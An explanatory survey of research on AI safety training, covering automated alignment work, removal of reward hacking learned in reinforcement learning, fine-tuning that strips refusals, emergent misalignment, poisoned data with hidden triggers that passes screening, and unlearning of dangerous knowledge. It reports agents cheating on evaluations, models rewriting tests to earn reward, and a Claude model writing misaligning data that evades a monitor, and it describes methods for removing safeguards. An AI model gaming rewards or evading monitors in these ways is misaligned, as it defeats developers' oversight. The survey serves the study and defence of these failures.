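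The best methods also beat the ideas of 28 experienced researchers on the seven failures that the researchers proposed ideas for. But the researchers could not revise their ideas after seeing results. The agents' winning method was also the best of about 150 attempts, so some of its lead may be luck.

The agents had to avoid damaging the model's general abilities, but a method could lower a score by about 11 to 13 percentage points and still pass the check. The best method for each of the ten failures lowered the model's score on a test of following explicit instructions, and five of them lowered it by 9.5 to 12 points. The method against reward hacking, which means earning a reward without doing what the developer wanted, also lowered the score on school mathematics by 10 points. The samples were small enough that some of these drops could be noise, but a drop for all ten is unlikely to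 be due to chance. The check did not test separately for false refusals, although later runs on larger models rejected methods that increased them.

Chen and colleagues also tried the approach on a much stronger model. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. After training on only about 2,400 examples, this early version scored 65% on the Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released model.

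All of this works only for failures that somebody has already noticed and built a test for. A problem that first appears in the most advanced models has no test yet, and one that appears only after days of agent work would take far longer than 30 minutes to observe. Public tests also only approximate how a model behaves in use, and Chen and colleagues did not check whether the improvements persist after long reinforcement learning on other tasks.

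The agents also cheated sometimes. A monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly agents rerunning the same method in the hope of getting a higher score by chance. None of these became a reported result, but the researchers note that the agents were not trying hard to hide their cheating.

### Deleting bad habits learned in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can teach a model to misbehave, because the model learns whatever earns the reward. If a coding task rewards passing a test, the model may rewrite the test. The usual remedy is to monitor for cheating and penalise every attempt the monitor flags. But if the monitor misses some kinds of cheating, the penalty steers the model towards those.

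In October 2026 researchers described another use for a faulty monitor. The method in Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, is called GRAFT. It freezes the original model and adds two small groups of neurons, or adapters, to every layer. With x as the input to a layer's existing neurons, the output becomes:

```
output = f(x) + g_R(x) + g_F(x)
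```

Here f is the frozen original model, g_R is the "retain" adapter and g_F is the "forget" adapter. Training normally changes both adapters. When the monitor flags an attempt, training changes only the forget adapter and doubles the size of that change. The doubling keeps the total update towards rewarded behaviour the same, since a smaller update would act as a hidden penalty. The model also trains on a separate task with only the retain adapter switched on, so that it learns to work without the forget adapter, which the developer deletes at the end. Researchers have applied the same idea, called gradient routing, to dangerous knowledge.

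The main experiment used Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, on an arithmetic puzzle. The model had to combine a list of numbers to reach a target, and it returned its solution and the code that checked it. It could cheat by replacing the check with one that always passed, by removing the rule that each number be used once, or by substituting an easier puzzle. The monitor caught every case of the first trick and none of the other two.

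With a penalty, the model stopped replacing the check but removed the rule in about 26% of attempts. A developer relying on the monitor would have seen no cheating. With GRAFT, the model replaced the check in up to 38% of attempts before the deletion. After the deletion, it cheated in 1.6% of attempts, compared with 4.7% before reinforcement learning. It solved 79% of puzzles when cheating was impossible, up from 60%, so the deletion preserved most of the benefit of training.

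The other tricks may have stayed rare because the model already had an easy way to earn the full reward and had little to gain by finding another. This wouldn't explain the results of some smaller experiments, where the model used tricks that the monitor missed all through training but largely stopped once the forget adapter was removed. Ward and colleagues suggest that the forget adapter had already learned much of what those tricks required, leaving less for the retain adapter to learn.

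Those experiments used a model with 135 million weights on six toy tasks. In one, the model earned extra reward for padding its answers with words such as "actually", which the monitor flagged, or "indeed", which it missed. The model cheated less after training with GRAFT than with penalties, and GRAFT often reduced cheating substantially even when the monitor caught only a tenth of the cases it could recognise. But when the researchers swapped the flagged and missed words in an addition task, the final model cheated about 60% of the time.

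GRAFT often reduced the model's useful performance somewhat on these tasks, whereas penalties left the model better at the intended work. Flagged and unflagged attempts both train the forget adapter, so deleting it also removes some of the skill. The Qwen model showed a similar loss on four variations of other coding tasks, where deleting the adapter lowered its scores by 3 to 7 points. It cheated hardly more than the original model on those tasks. If a model learns to cheat on every attempt, it never practises the real task, so there is no useful skill to keep.

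For a larger test, the researchers fine-tuned a model with 32 billion weights on recordings of coding agents. Half the recordings contained cheating, but only a fifth of those were labelled as cheating. The model trained with GRAFT never cheated on 99 new tasks, even when instructed to. A model trained on perfectly filtered recordings, given the same instructions, cheated on about 30% of tasks and solved about as many honestly. Without instructions to cheat, most methods produced little cheating, and the two adapters without routing solved more tasks than GRAFT did. The researchers trained only one model per method, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

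In one variation of the arithmetic puzzle, where only half the prompts allowed cheating, a simpler method called inoculation prompting matched GRAFT on both cheating and puzzles solved. It tells the model to cheat during training and drops that instruction afterwards. Ward and colleagues also picked tasks on which penalties were known to fail. Their monitors in the reinforcement learning experiments were simple rules with fixed blind spots, whereas developers are more likely to use another language model, whose mistakes would be harder to predict.

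## What later fine-tuning does to refusals and wider behaviour

All the training described so far happens before anyone outside the developer can change the model. When customers or people who have downloaded the weights fine-tune it, its refusals usually weaken, sometimes after very little training and sometimes without anyone intending it. Fine-tuning can also change how a model behaves on subjects that aren't in the new data.

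### Why a little training can undo a lot

Fine-tuning changes the weights to make the user's example answers more likely. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, write this as minimising a sum over the examples:

```
Σ −log p(aᵢ | uᵢ; θ + Δθ)
```

Here uᵢ is a request and any standing instructions to the model, aᵢ is the wanted answer, θ is the weights of the released model, and Δθ is the change to them. Each term shrinks as the wanted answer becomes more probable.

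Suppose a theatre fine-tunes the magicians' chatbot on questions about tickets and opening hours. None of these questions are about card tricks, so nothing in the training preserves the chatbot's refusals. A version that gives the secrets away scores as well as one that keeps them, and every example rewards the model for doing what the user asked. If a rival magician instead fine-tunes the chatbot on ten answered questions about tricks, the training loss falls as the refusals weaken.

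If the refusals are only a thin wrapper, as work by Jain and colleagues suggests, removing them should also take far less training than teaching the model the subject would.

People with a model's weights can even remove its refusals without any training, by deleting the internal pattern associated with refusing. Models altered this way are usually called "abliterated". In November 2026, *Ghost Hunt* (Harabor, Ye and colleagues) counted over 9,000 models with that word in their names on the sharing site Hugging Face. Some have millions of downloads.

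### From ten harmful examples to ordinary data

In 2023, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned two chatbots, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo (through OpenAI's own service) and a small version of Meta's open-weight Llama 2. They sent each model 330 harmful requests from 11 categories that the companies' usage policies prohibit, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the share of answers graded 5, the most harmful, before and after fine-tuning.

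| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples teaching obedience, none openly harmful | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| A public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Another such set | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |

The starting rates differ because each dataset came with its own standing instructions. Training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20. Training Llama 2 on the same ten examples took five weight updates, while its safety training had used thousands or even millions of examples.

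The ordinary datasets did much less damage, but they matter more to most customers. Qi and colleagues suggest that the model may lose some of its safety training, or that training it to be helpful may make it less cautious. Refusals about malware and fraud were among those that weakened most. A school that adapts a chatbot for its pupils will probably check whether the lessons improved, but may never find out that the chatbot has also become more likely to help with fraud.

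These figures are for models and safeguards from 2023, and Qi and colleagues told OpenAI about their results before publishing them. They tried only a few ways of running the training, while someone who holds a model's weights can try dozens and keep the best.

### TamperBench: 21 models and nine kinds of modification

Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) imitated that more persistent attacker in *TamperBench*. They tested 21 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families, most with 8 billion weights or fewer, against nine kinds of modification. Two were fine-tuning on harmless data, one updating all the weights and the other using LoRA. Six were harmful fine-tuning, including training in several languages and training the model to comply with particular trick prompts. The ninth altered the model's internal activity while it ran, without changing the weights.

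A search program ran 40 trials with different training settings for each pairing of model and modification, about 7,500 trials in all. Hossain and colleagues reported the most harmful result from each search. Without such a search, a model can look sturdy simply because the tester chose poor settings.

They measured harm with StrongREJECT, an automated grader that scores each answer to a harmful request from 0 to 1. Refusals score low, and more specific and convincing answers score higher. The grader doesn't check whether instructions would work, so a convincing answer can score highly even if it is wrong.

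For this reason, a trial counted only if the model's score on MMLU-Pro, a general test of knowledge and reasoning, fell by no more than 10% of its original value. Qwen3-8B started at 59%, so it had to stay above about 53%. When Hossain and colleagues dropped the limit and looked only for the highest harm score, they got a version of Qwen3-8B that scored 18% on MMLU-Pro. That version would comply with almost any request, but its answers would be of little use to someone planning an attack.

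Even with the limit, all 21 models exceeded 0.74 under at least one modification. These included five versions of Llama 3 that other researchers had trained to resist tampering or trick prompts. Undefended models with 7 or 8 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90.

The six kinds of harmful fine-tuning had average scores between 0.76 and 0.84. LoRA, which needs less memory, averaged 0.81, compared with 0.82 for training all the weights, so limited memory does little to hold an attacker back. The two harmless kinds of fine-tuning also raised the scores, which confirms on newer models what was found in 2023. But for these too, the search picked the most harmful of 40 attempts, so a customer who fine-tunes once with standard settings should usually see less damage.

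In a smaller trial, larger models were no safer than smaller ones. After LoRA training on just 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B reached 0.93, against 0.83 for Llama 3 8B, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, against 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

### Opposite results for Llama 3 and Qwen3

Hossain and colleagues also compared base models with post-trained versions. Refusals come from post-training, so one might expect it to help. The table shows average harmfulness after the malicious modifications, as scored by a second version of the grader.

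| Model | Base | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Llama 3 1B | 0.57 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3 3B | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.73 | 0.76 |

After tampering, post-trained Qwen3 models were less harmful than their base versions, while post-trained Llama 3 models were more harmful. Refusal rates and answer quality, which are separate parts of the score, help to explain the difference. The base and post-trained Llama models refused about equally often, but the post-trained ones gave better answers to harmful requests. The post-trained Qwen models refused more often than their base versions and gave worse answers.

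So post-training can make a model more useful to an attacker by making it better at answering questions in general. A lower score after tampering therefore does not prove that a model's refusals are sturdier, because some of the difference may come from the quality of its answers. The Qwen advantage was also small in the worst case, where the 4-billion-weight model scored 0.85 with post-training and 0.89 without it by the main grader.

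### Thousands of steps or several hundred

Researchers who build defences often report that their models withstand thousands or tens of thousands of steps (weight updates) of harmful fine-tuning. Hossain and colleagues cite a 2025 review by Casper and colleagues, which found that the best models withstood only several hundred steps when outside researchers tested them.

Differences in test design probably account for much of this gap. Defenders choose their own attacks, settings and measures, and they may stop searching once their defence looks good. In one TamperBench experiment, a defence cut the harm score of Qwen3-8B from 0.56 to 0.07 against a deliberately weakened attack. Against the full-strength attack, neither of the two defences tested kept any model's score below 0.82. A claim about durability therefore means little without details of which attacks were used, how much searching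 was done and how much loss of ability was allowed.

TamperBench measured refusals, so its results are weak evidence about models that never learned the dangerous material. Most of the models it tested are also small by current standards, and a small model that never refuses may still know too little to help with a weapon.

### Narrow bad data and broad misconduct

Besides removing refusals, fine-tuning can make a model misbehave in areas unrelated to its training. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on code with security flaws. When people then asked it about things unrelated to programming, it sometimes told them to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick money or advocated wiping out humanity. The researchers called this spread from one narrow kind of bad behaviour to many others "emergent misalignment".

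Wang, Dupre la Tour and colleagues (2026), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, also produced the effect under a range of conditions, including reinforcement learning on reasoning models. Their explanation is that pretraining teaches a model to imitate many kinds of character, and that bad examples strengthen the unpleasant ones.

*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) found support for this in four open-weight models. The researchers used a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into recognisable patterns, called features. Fine-tuning on bad data strengthened features related to deception, manipulation and sarcasm, and weakened those related to safety and to being an assistant. Turning up a single feature could make a well-behaved model misbehave in up to 62% of its answers, and adjusting features in a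 misaligned model could bring it almost back to normal.

Vetter and colleagues then trained models on human-written documents related to these features. This did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but training on question-and-answer pairs that a model had written from the same content did. The form of the data therefore matters as well as its subject.

Bad behaviour spreads easily, whereas good behaviour often fails to, as Lindsey wrote of Claude. *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* (Soligo and colleagues, 2026) partly explains why. A model can learn to misbehave only on the narrow subject, but the researchers had to add a penalty to the training to achieve this. Without the penalty, the model learned general misbehaviour, which fitted the training examples better and was more stable when the researchers disturbed it. In the magicians' case, it may be easier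 to train a chatbot to give bad advice in general than to give bad advice only about card tricks.

### How common is it?

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) made the broadest comparison so far in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause the effect, then tested them with 3,202 questions and prompts covering eight kinds of bad behaviour. They left out questions on the training data's subject, since a model trained on bad medical advice will give more of it. For 12 of the datasets, they also trained a control model on the same requests with good answers, and the controls barely changed.

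For each behaviour they calculated how much of the possible worsening had occurred:

```
shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)
```

If a model deceived users in 20% of answers before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the shift is 0.5, because the rate has moved half the way from 20% to 100%. The table shows the average shift over all datasets. The last column covers questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

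| Model | All behaviours | Deception | Weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.176 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.080 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.036 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.035 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.024 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.053 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.000 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 |

The models differ enormously, and size doesn't explain the differences. Deception rose the most in nearly every model, though it was already common before the fine-tuning, at 46% to 70%. Help with weapons rose the least. Someone who wants a model's help with a weapon would therefore find emergent misalignment a poor substitute for harmful fine-tuning on that subject. It is more of a problem for ordinary customers, who may end up with a model that deceives them.

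The two newest models changed least, possibly because recent training protects against the effect. Domingues and colleagues offer another explanation for Qwen3.8, which has an unusual design: the LoRA training left an important part of most of its layers untouched. Ministral's result may instead overstate the effect, because its scores on general tests fell by nearly 7 points and some of its bad answers may just be mistakes. The researchers ran each combination of model and dataset only once and relied on language models to judge the answers.

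Earlier measurements are even less reliable. Most studies used the same small set of questions as Betley and colleagues, often only eight. Domingues and colleagues trained models on insecure code, and the models showed no misalignment on those eight questions even though their discrimination scores had worsened. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, fine-tuned models on data with no malicious content, such as unusual aesthetic preferences or toilet humour. On the usual questions, about 5% of the coherent answers counted as misaligned, close to the 4% that another team had reported for insecure code. A rate that low may show only that fine-tuning has disrupted the model.

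The usual remedies for emergent misalignment can also hide it. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2026), a digest of research papers, developers can suppress it on the standard test by mixing in good data, training on helpful and harmless answers afterwards, or using inoculation prompting, but the misconduct returns when a prompt resembles the original bad training data.

### Data that passes screening

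Companies screen training data to try to prevent all this, both in their own training and in customers'. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well such screening works at Anthropic. The researchers told a Claude model to write training data that would misalign a small research model and still pass a monitor similar to the ones the company uses. Claude could practise against the monitor, and with enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the bad behaviour in fiction and role-play.

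The researchers deliberately favoured the attacker by allowing unlimited practice against the monitor, which an outside attacker would not normally get. Anthropic also uses other defences. Still, the result shows that a clean screening report does not prove that data is safe. It also complicates the use of stories as good training data, since a monitor has to distinguish stories that teach a model to behave well from those that teach it to behave badly.

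Screening has another weakness that checking individual examples more accurately would not fix. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that a poisoned dataset can have little effect alone but a strong one after someone adds clean data. The effect is a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the prompt contains a certain trigger.

Their simplest experiment used a harmless behaviour. They told the open-weight model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German, then had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German in them, for a user called Michael. A fresh copy of the model fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 ordinary lists written for other users to the training data, the model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and continued to answer everyone else in English. Training for longer on Michael's lists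 alone had no such effect, and using twenty times as many of his lists raised the rate to only 4%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast between the poisoned and clean lists explains this. In the poisoned lists, the name Michael always appears with the task of listing numbers, so the model can associate their oddity with the task. It then behaves normally when Michael asks for a short story. The clean lists involve the same task without the oddity, so only the name can explain the difference.

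A weaker form of the effect occurred with misconduct. The training examples showed a model gaming the way its work was graded, under an instruction to do so. After training on these alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that instruction, about the same as before training. Training with four-fifths of the examples replaced by clean ones raised the rate to 15.7%. The rate did not rise under a normal instruction, so a tester who didn't know the trigger would have missed the change.

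These experiments used small models, and the effect required enough poisoned examples, each containing a trigger. The clean data worked best when it closely resembled the poisoned examples. But a company that checks each batch of data by training a test model on it could approve a batch that becomes harmful when combined with the rest of the training data.

### What providers of hosted fine-tuning can check

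A company that sells fine-tuning has several chances to intervene, because it sees the data first, controls the training and runs the altered model afterwards. Qi and colleagues tried three kinds of check on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Their percentages are from 2023, but the weaknesses they found are similar to those in the 2026 work.

They first tested whether screening could catch harmful training data. OpenAI's general moderation tool flagged only 17 of their 100 harmful requests and 21 of the answers, and the screening built into its fine-tuning service stopped none of them. GPT-4, used as a judge, flagged all 100, so a more capable model can catch openly harmful examples. But even GPT-4 flagged none of the ten examples that taught obedience. Hossain and colleagues note that attackers can also mix a small share of harmful examples into ordinary data, and the ordinary datasets that weakened refusals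 contained no harmful examples to screen out.

Providers could instead judge a dataset as a whole. In *Alignment Forecasting* (2026), a language model rates a dataset on four properties associated with emergent misalignment to predict, before training, whether the data will cause it. The model can also flag the rows that seem likely to contribute. This might catch data with no openly harmful content, although an attacker who could query the forecaster could practise against it, as Claude did against Anthropic's monitor.

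A provider can also add its own safety examples to the customer's data. Qi and colleagues mixed 100 refusals into the 100 harmful examples, which cut the share of worst-grade answers from 91.8% to 23.0%. Adding safety examples to ordinary data cut it from 31.8% to about 20%. These are large reductions for little effort, but the model was still less safe than before fine-tuning in every case.

After a customer fine-tunes a model, the provider can test it on a set of harmful requests and withhold it if it answers too many. To see whether an attacker could evade this test, Qi and colleagues fine-tuned a model to refuse harmful requests unless they contained a secret phrase. The model's answers received the worst harmfulness grade on 4.2% of requests without the phrase, not far above the original model's 1.8%, and on 63.3% of requests with it. The test therefore works well when customers have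 weakened a model by accident, but poorly when an attacker has planned for it.

If fine-tuning stops a model from refusing, the provider's filters still screen live requests and answers. These filters are less useful against emergent misalignment, because a classifier built to detect weapons and malware content isn't designed to flag lies or bad financial advice.

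## Removing knowledge after training

Refusal training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, so unlearning tries to remove it from the finished model. A developer could instead delete the dangerous text and pretrain again, but *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) calls this impractical because pretraining datasets are so large. Unlearning needs only a short fine-tuning run, such as the 150 updates used in the experiments in *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025).

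Li and colleagues thought unlearning would suit hosted models especially well, because the provider can apply it before release and again after a customer fine-tunes the model. Anyone who then gets past the refusals should find little dangerous knowledge left in the model.

### Replacing activations with noise

The simplest unlearning method, gradient ascent, reverses ordinary training to make dangerous text less probable. Developers usually combine it with normal training on the retain domain. Even this combination can badly damage a model. In *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) found that it cut a model's conversation score from 7.8 out of 10 to 1.3.

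Many newer methods work on activations, the numbers that each layer of the network passes to the next as it processes a token. Li and colleagues introduced the best-known of these methods, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), along with the WMDP test. It pushes the activations for forget text towards a random vector and holds those for retain text where they were. Its loss has one part for each:

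```
L = E_forget[ ‖h(t) − c·u‖² ] + α · E_retain[ ‖h(t) − h₀(t)‖² ]
```

- h(t) is the activation for token t at a chosen layer of the model in training, and h₀(t) is the same activation in a frozen copy of the original.
- u is a random vector of length 1, which the developer draws once and then keeps.
- c sets the length of the target vector.
- α sets how strongly training protects the retain text.
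- E is the average over the tokens of the forget or retain text.

Suppose the magicians apply RMU to the chatbot pretrained on conjuring manuals, and that its activations are just two numbers. A token in an explanation of the vanishing card has the activation (4, 1). With u = (0.6, 0.8) and c = 5, the target is (3, 4), so the forget part of the loss is 1² + 3² = 10. A token in the rules of poker has the activation (1, 2), the same as in the frozen copy, so the retain part is 0.

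After some training, the card-trick activation has moved to (3, 3) and the poker activation has drifted to (1.1, 2). The forget part of the loss has fallen to 1. The retain part is 0.01, and multiplying it by α = 100 gives 1, so the total loss is 2. A drift of 0.1 in the poker activation therefore adds as much to the loss as leaving the card-trick activation a full unit from its target.

Real activations contain thousands of numbers. If training succeeds, later layers receive much the same meaningless vector for every forbidden subject, so they lack the information needed to answer. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes Adaptive RMU, a variant that makes the target vector's magnitude proportional to that of the original activation.

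### Circuit breaking

Zou and colleagues introduced circuit breaking in 2024 to interrupt a model while it is producing a harmful answer. It has no fixed target. It turns the activations on harmful text until they are at right angles (orthogonal) to the originals, and a retain term like RMU's protects everything else. The harmful part of the loss is the cosine of the angle between the new and old activations, with negative values counted as zero:

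```
max(0, h·h₀ / (‖h‖ ‖h₀‖))
```

For the card trick, the original activation (4, 1) has a cosine of 1 with itself. If training turns it to (1, 4), the cosine falls to 8/17, or about 0.47. At (−1, 4), the cosine is 0 and training stops turning the activation. Turning it further, to (−4, −1), would be a mistake because the later layers could recover the original by reversing the signs.

Another variant adds latent adversarial training. At each step, an algorithm searches for a small change to the model's activations that would bring the harmful answer back, and the model then trains to withhold the answer despite that change. Many different prompts might alter the activations in similar ways, so this training could also protect against attacks nobody has thought of yet.

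### Recovery after a little fine-tuning

Either method might hide dangerous knowledge instead of erasing it. *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety* (Łucki, Wei and colleagues, 2024) tested this on Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. RMU had lowered the model's score on WMDP-Bio from 64.4% to 29.9%, close to guessing. Fine-tuning it on ten examples from the retain set of general biology raised the score to 61.6%. Ten texts on other subjects can't teach a model the answers to hundreds of questions about advanced virology, so RMU had probably hidden most of the knowledge rather than erased it.

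They also trained a version of Zephyr with DPO to refuse questions on the same subjects. Its score went from 27.9% to 57.0% after ten such examples, so RMU resisted this attack no better than refusal training did.

In another attack, which left the weights unchanged, they compared the activations of the original and altered models, found the direction in each layer that accounted for the difference, and deleted it while the model ran. The RMU model then scored 64.7%, slightly above the original. The attack uses the original model to find those directions, but deleting one direction per layer seems unlikely to supply the answers to so many questions.

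Li and colleagues designed RMU to defend against users who can only send prompts. Łucki and colleagues found text that raised the score to 53.9% when placed before any question, but they needed the model's weights to compute it.

In a broader comparison, Che and colleagues applied eight unlearning methods to Llama 3 8B Instruct and saved eight versions from each. Adding one public model brought the total to 65 models. They then ran five attacks that search for prompts and six that tamper with activations or weights. For each unlearning method, the table shows the version that best combined a low WMDP-Bio score with good general abilities.

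| Method | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering | Conversation, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| RMU with latent adversarial training | 32% | 39% | 64% | 7.1 |
| Circuit breaking | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Tamper attack resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

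Circuit breaking held up very well against prompt-based attacks, which makes it useful for a hosted model, but tampering restored nearly all the removed knowledge. Sixteen fine-tuning steps undid leading methods. Latent adversarial training didn't help RMU resist tampering. The one method that withstood tampering was designed to do so, but it left the model barely able to hold a conversation.

Some of the fine-tuning in this comparison used papers from the forget set, so the models may have relearned part of the material. Training a model on a fact can teach it that fact, so a high score afterwards doesn't show whether the fact was there before.

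### Relearning or uncovering

Deeb and Roger found a way to test whether unlearning removes knowledge or only hides it. Suppose the magicians use unlearning to remove the names of the people who invented 100 card tricks. A tester then trains the chatbot on 80 of the names and asks about the other 20. The 80 names don't help the chatbot work out the other 20, because knowing who invented one trick doesn't reveal who invented another. If the chatbot now gets most of the 20 right, it must still have had those names in its weights, and the training only made it start using them again.

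The real experiments used Llama 3 8B and several sets of 785 facts, such as the years of events in the 20th century. Deeb and Roger ran unlearning on the whole set, retrained the model on 628 facts and tested it on the remaining 157. They also changed the format, using plain text for the unlearning and multiple-choice questions for the retraining and the test. As a baseline, they gave the original model the same retraining:

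```
recovery rate = held-out accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining
                / held-out accuracy of the original model after retraining
```

If the original model gets 80% of the held-out questions right and the unlearned model gets 72%, the recovery rate is 90%. Guessing randomly among four options would give a rate of about 31%.

The methods tested were RMU, gradient ascent with a retain term, and training on random wrong answers. When unlearning did little damage to other knowledge, the recovery rate for knowledge from pretraining was at least 88% with every method. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on the retain questions to 25%, retraining still brought back much of the supposedly removed knowledge.

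The method depends on the facts being independent of each other. To check this, Deeb and Roger assigned random birthdays to made-up people, took a model that had never seen them, and retrained it on some. It scored only 31% on the rest, little better than guessing. They also built a model in which they knew the birthdays were hidden but still present, by teaching them to the first half of the layers and running unlearning only on the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays fell to 35%, but retraining on some of them quickly brought accuracy on the others back to 83%.

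Results differed for facts that a model learned in ordinary fine-tuning. When Deeb and Roger fine-tuned a model on the invented birthdays and then removed them, the recovery rate stayed below 35% for two of the three methods but was high for RMU. Their early results had suggested otherwise, but a reviewer noticed that some names in the dataset had two different birthdays, as Roger explains in the blog post *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM*. Recently learned facts may be easier to erase than knowledge from pretraining, so researchers who test unlearning on invented facts can easily overestimate how well it works.

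A model could also pass this test and still have the knowledge. If unlearning hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not uncover the others. The test only works with separate facts, so it can't show whether a model has lost a skill such as writing exploits.

### Neurons that suppress an answer

By 2026 researchers had moved on to asking why the knowledge returns. *Erase or Hide?* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) measures how much each neuron contributes to an answer by multiplying the neuron's activation by the effect that a small change in it has on the answer's probability. The result is positive if the neuron promotes the answer and negative if it suppresses it.

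The main change after unlearning was that neurons other than those promoting the fact began to suppress it. If the fact had been erased, the neurons promoting it should have lost their influence. Later training can easily disturb the suppressing neurons, and the fact reappears.

Activations in the middle of a network can show whether unlearning has erased knowledge or only hidden it. Yang and colleagues checked whether these activations favoured the right answer over a random wrong one. In a model with no knowledge, they would do so half the time. After gradient ascent with a retain term, the figure was about 20% in some layers. A rate that far below chance requires some information about which answer is right.

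The SSIUU method adds a penalty whenever unlearning makes a neuron's influence more negative, so training has to weaken the neurons that promote the answer. It was tested on facts about celebrities, using a version of Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights. After retraining on a tenth of the removed facts, the model answered 15% of the remaining questions correctly, compared with 53% after RMU. After training on 1,000 ordinary instructions, the two methods were almost level, at 13% and 14%.

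These figures look better than they are. The questions had three options, so guessing would score 33%, but the researchers kept only questions the model had got wrong after unlearning. A low score may partly mean that the model repeated its wrong answers. They also tested the method on invented authors, but not on dangerous knowledge or larger models.

*Faithful Dual-constrained Erasure for Robust LLM Safety Alignment* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to WMDP. Its method, FDCU, multiplies each weight's update by two factors. The first shrinks updates to weights that matter for general knowledge. The second shrinks updates to about a twentieth of their size for weights that don't already promote the dangerous answer, because these could become suppressors.

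FDCU resisted retraining impressively on Llama 3 8B Instruct, where retraining on a fifth of the forget set raised the WMDP-Bio score only from 31.9% to 32.5%. An older method, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), did almost as well, with a rise from 32.4% to 33.4%. The attack was also mild, using LoRA with a single group of settings. Even when the model had been unlearned with plain gradient ascent, retraining raised its score only to 52.4%. A more persistent attacker would try many settings, as Hossain and colleagues did for refusals.

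### Changing the minor components

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, explain the fragility differently. Activations vary a great deal along a few directions, the dominant components, which carry what many texts have in common, such as topic and grammar. They vary much less along the many minor components, which carry details peculiar to one text. Xiao and colleagues found that unlearning mostly changes the dominant components and that retraining often reverses over 90% of those changes. With a simplified linear model of training, they estimate how much of the change along one direction retraining reverses:

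```
share recovered ≈ 1 − exp(−k·σ²·T)
```

Here σ² is the variance of the activations along that direction, T is the number of retraining steps, and k is a constant. If k·T is 3, a direction with a variance of 1 recovers 95% of the way, while a direction with a variance of 0.01 recovers only 3% and would need a hundred times as many steps to reach 95%.

Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), subtracts the dominant components from each activation before computing the loss. If the first number in the card trick's activation (4, 1) were the dominant component, subtracting it would leave only (0, 1) for computing the loss, so training would have to act on the second number.

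MCU can be added to other methods. The table shows results for WMDP-Bio on Llama 3.1 8B, using Deeb and Roger's held-out design. MLP breaking is closely related to circuit breaking, and CIR filters each weight update to remove the directions that many texts share.

| Method | General knowledge (MMLU) | WMDP-Bio after unlearning | Held-out questions after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 65.1% | 64.0% | – |
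| RMU | 45.5% | 26.7% | 49.8% |
| RMU + MCU | 46.5% | 28.0% | 48.7% |
| MLP breaking | 58.7% | 29.9% | 58.8% |
| MLP breaking + MCU | 60.3% | 29.1% | 57.5% |
| MLP breaking + CIR | 64.8% | 22.1% | 29.7% |
| MLP breaking + CIR + MCU | 64.5% | 22.8% | 26.4% |

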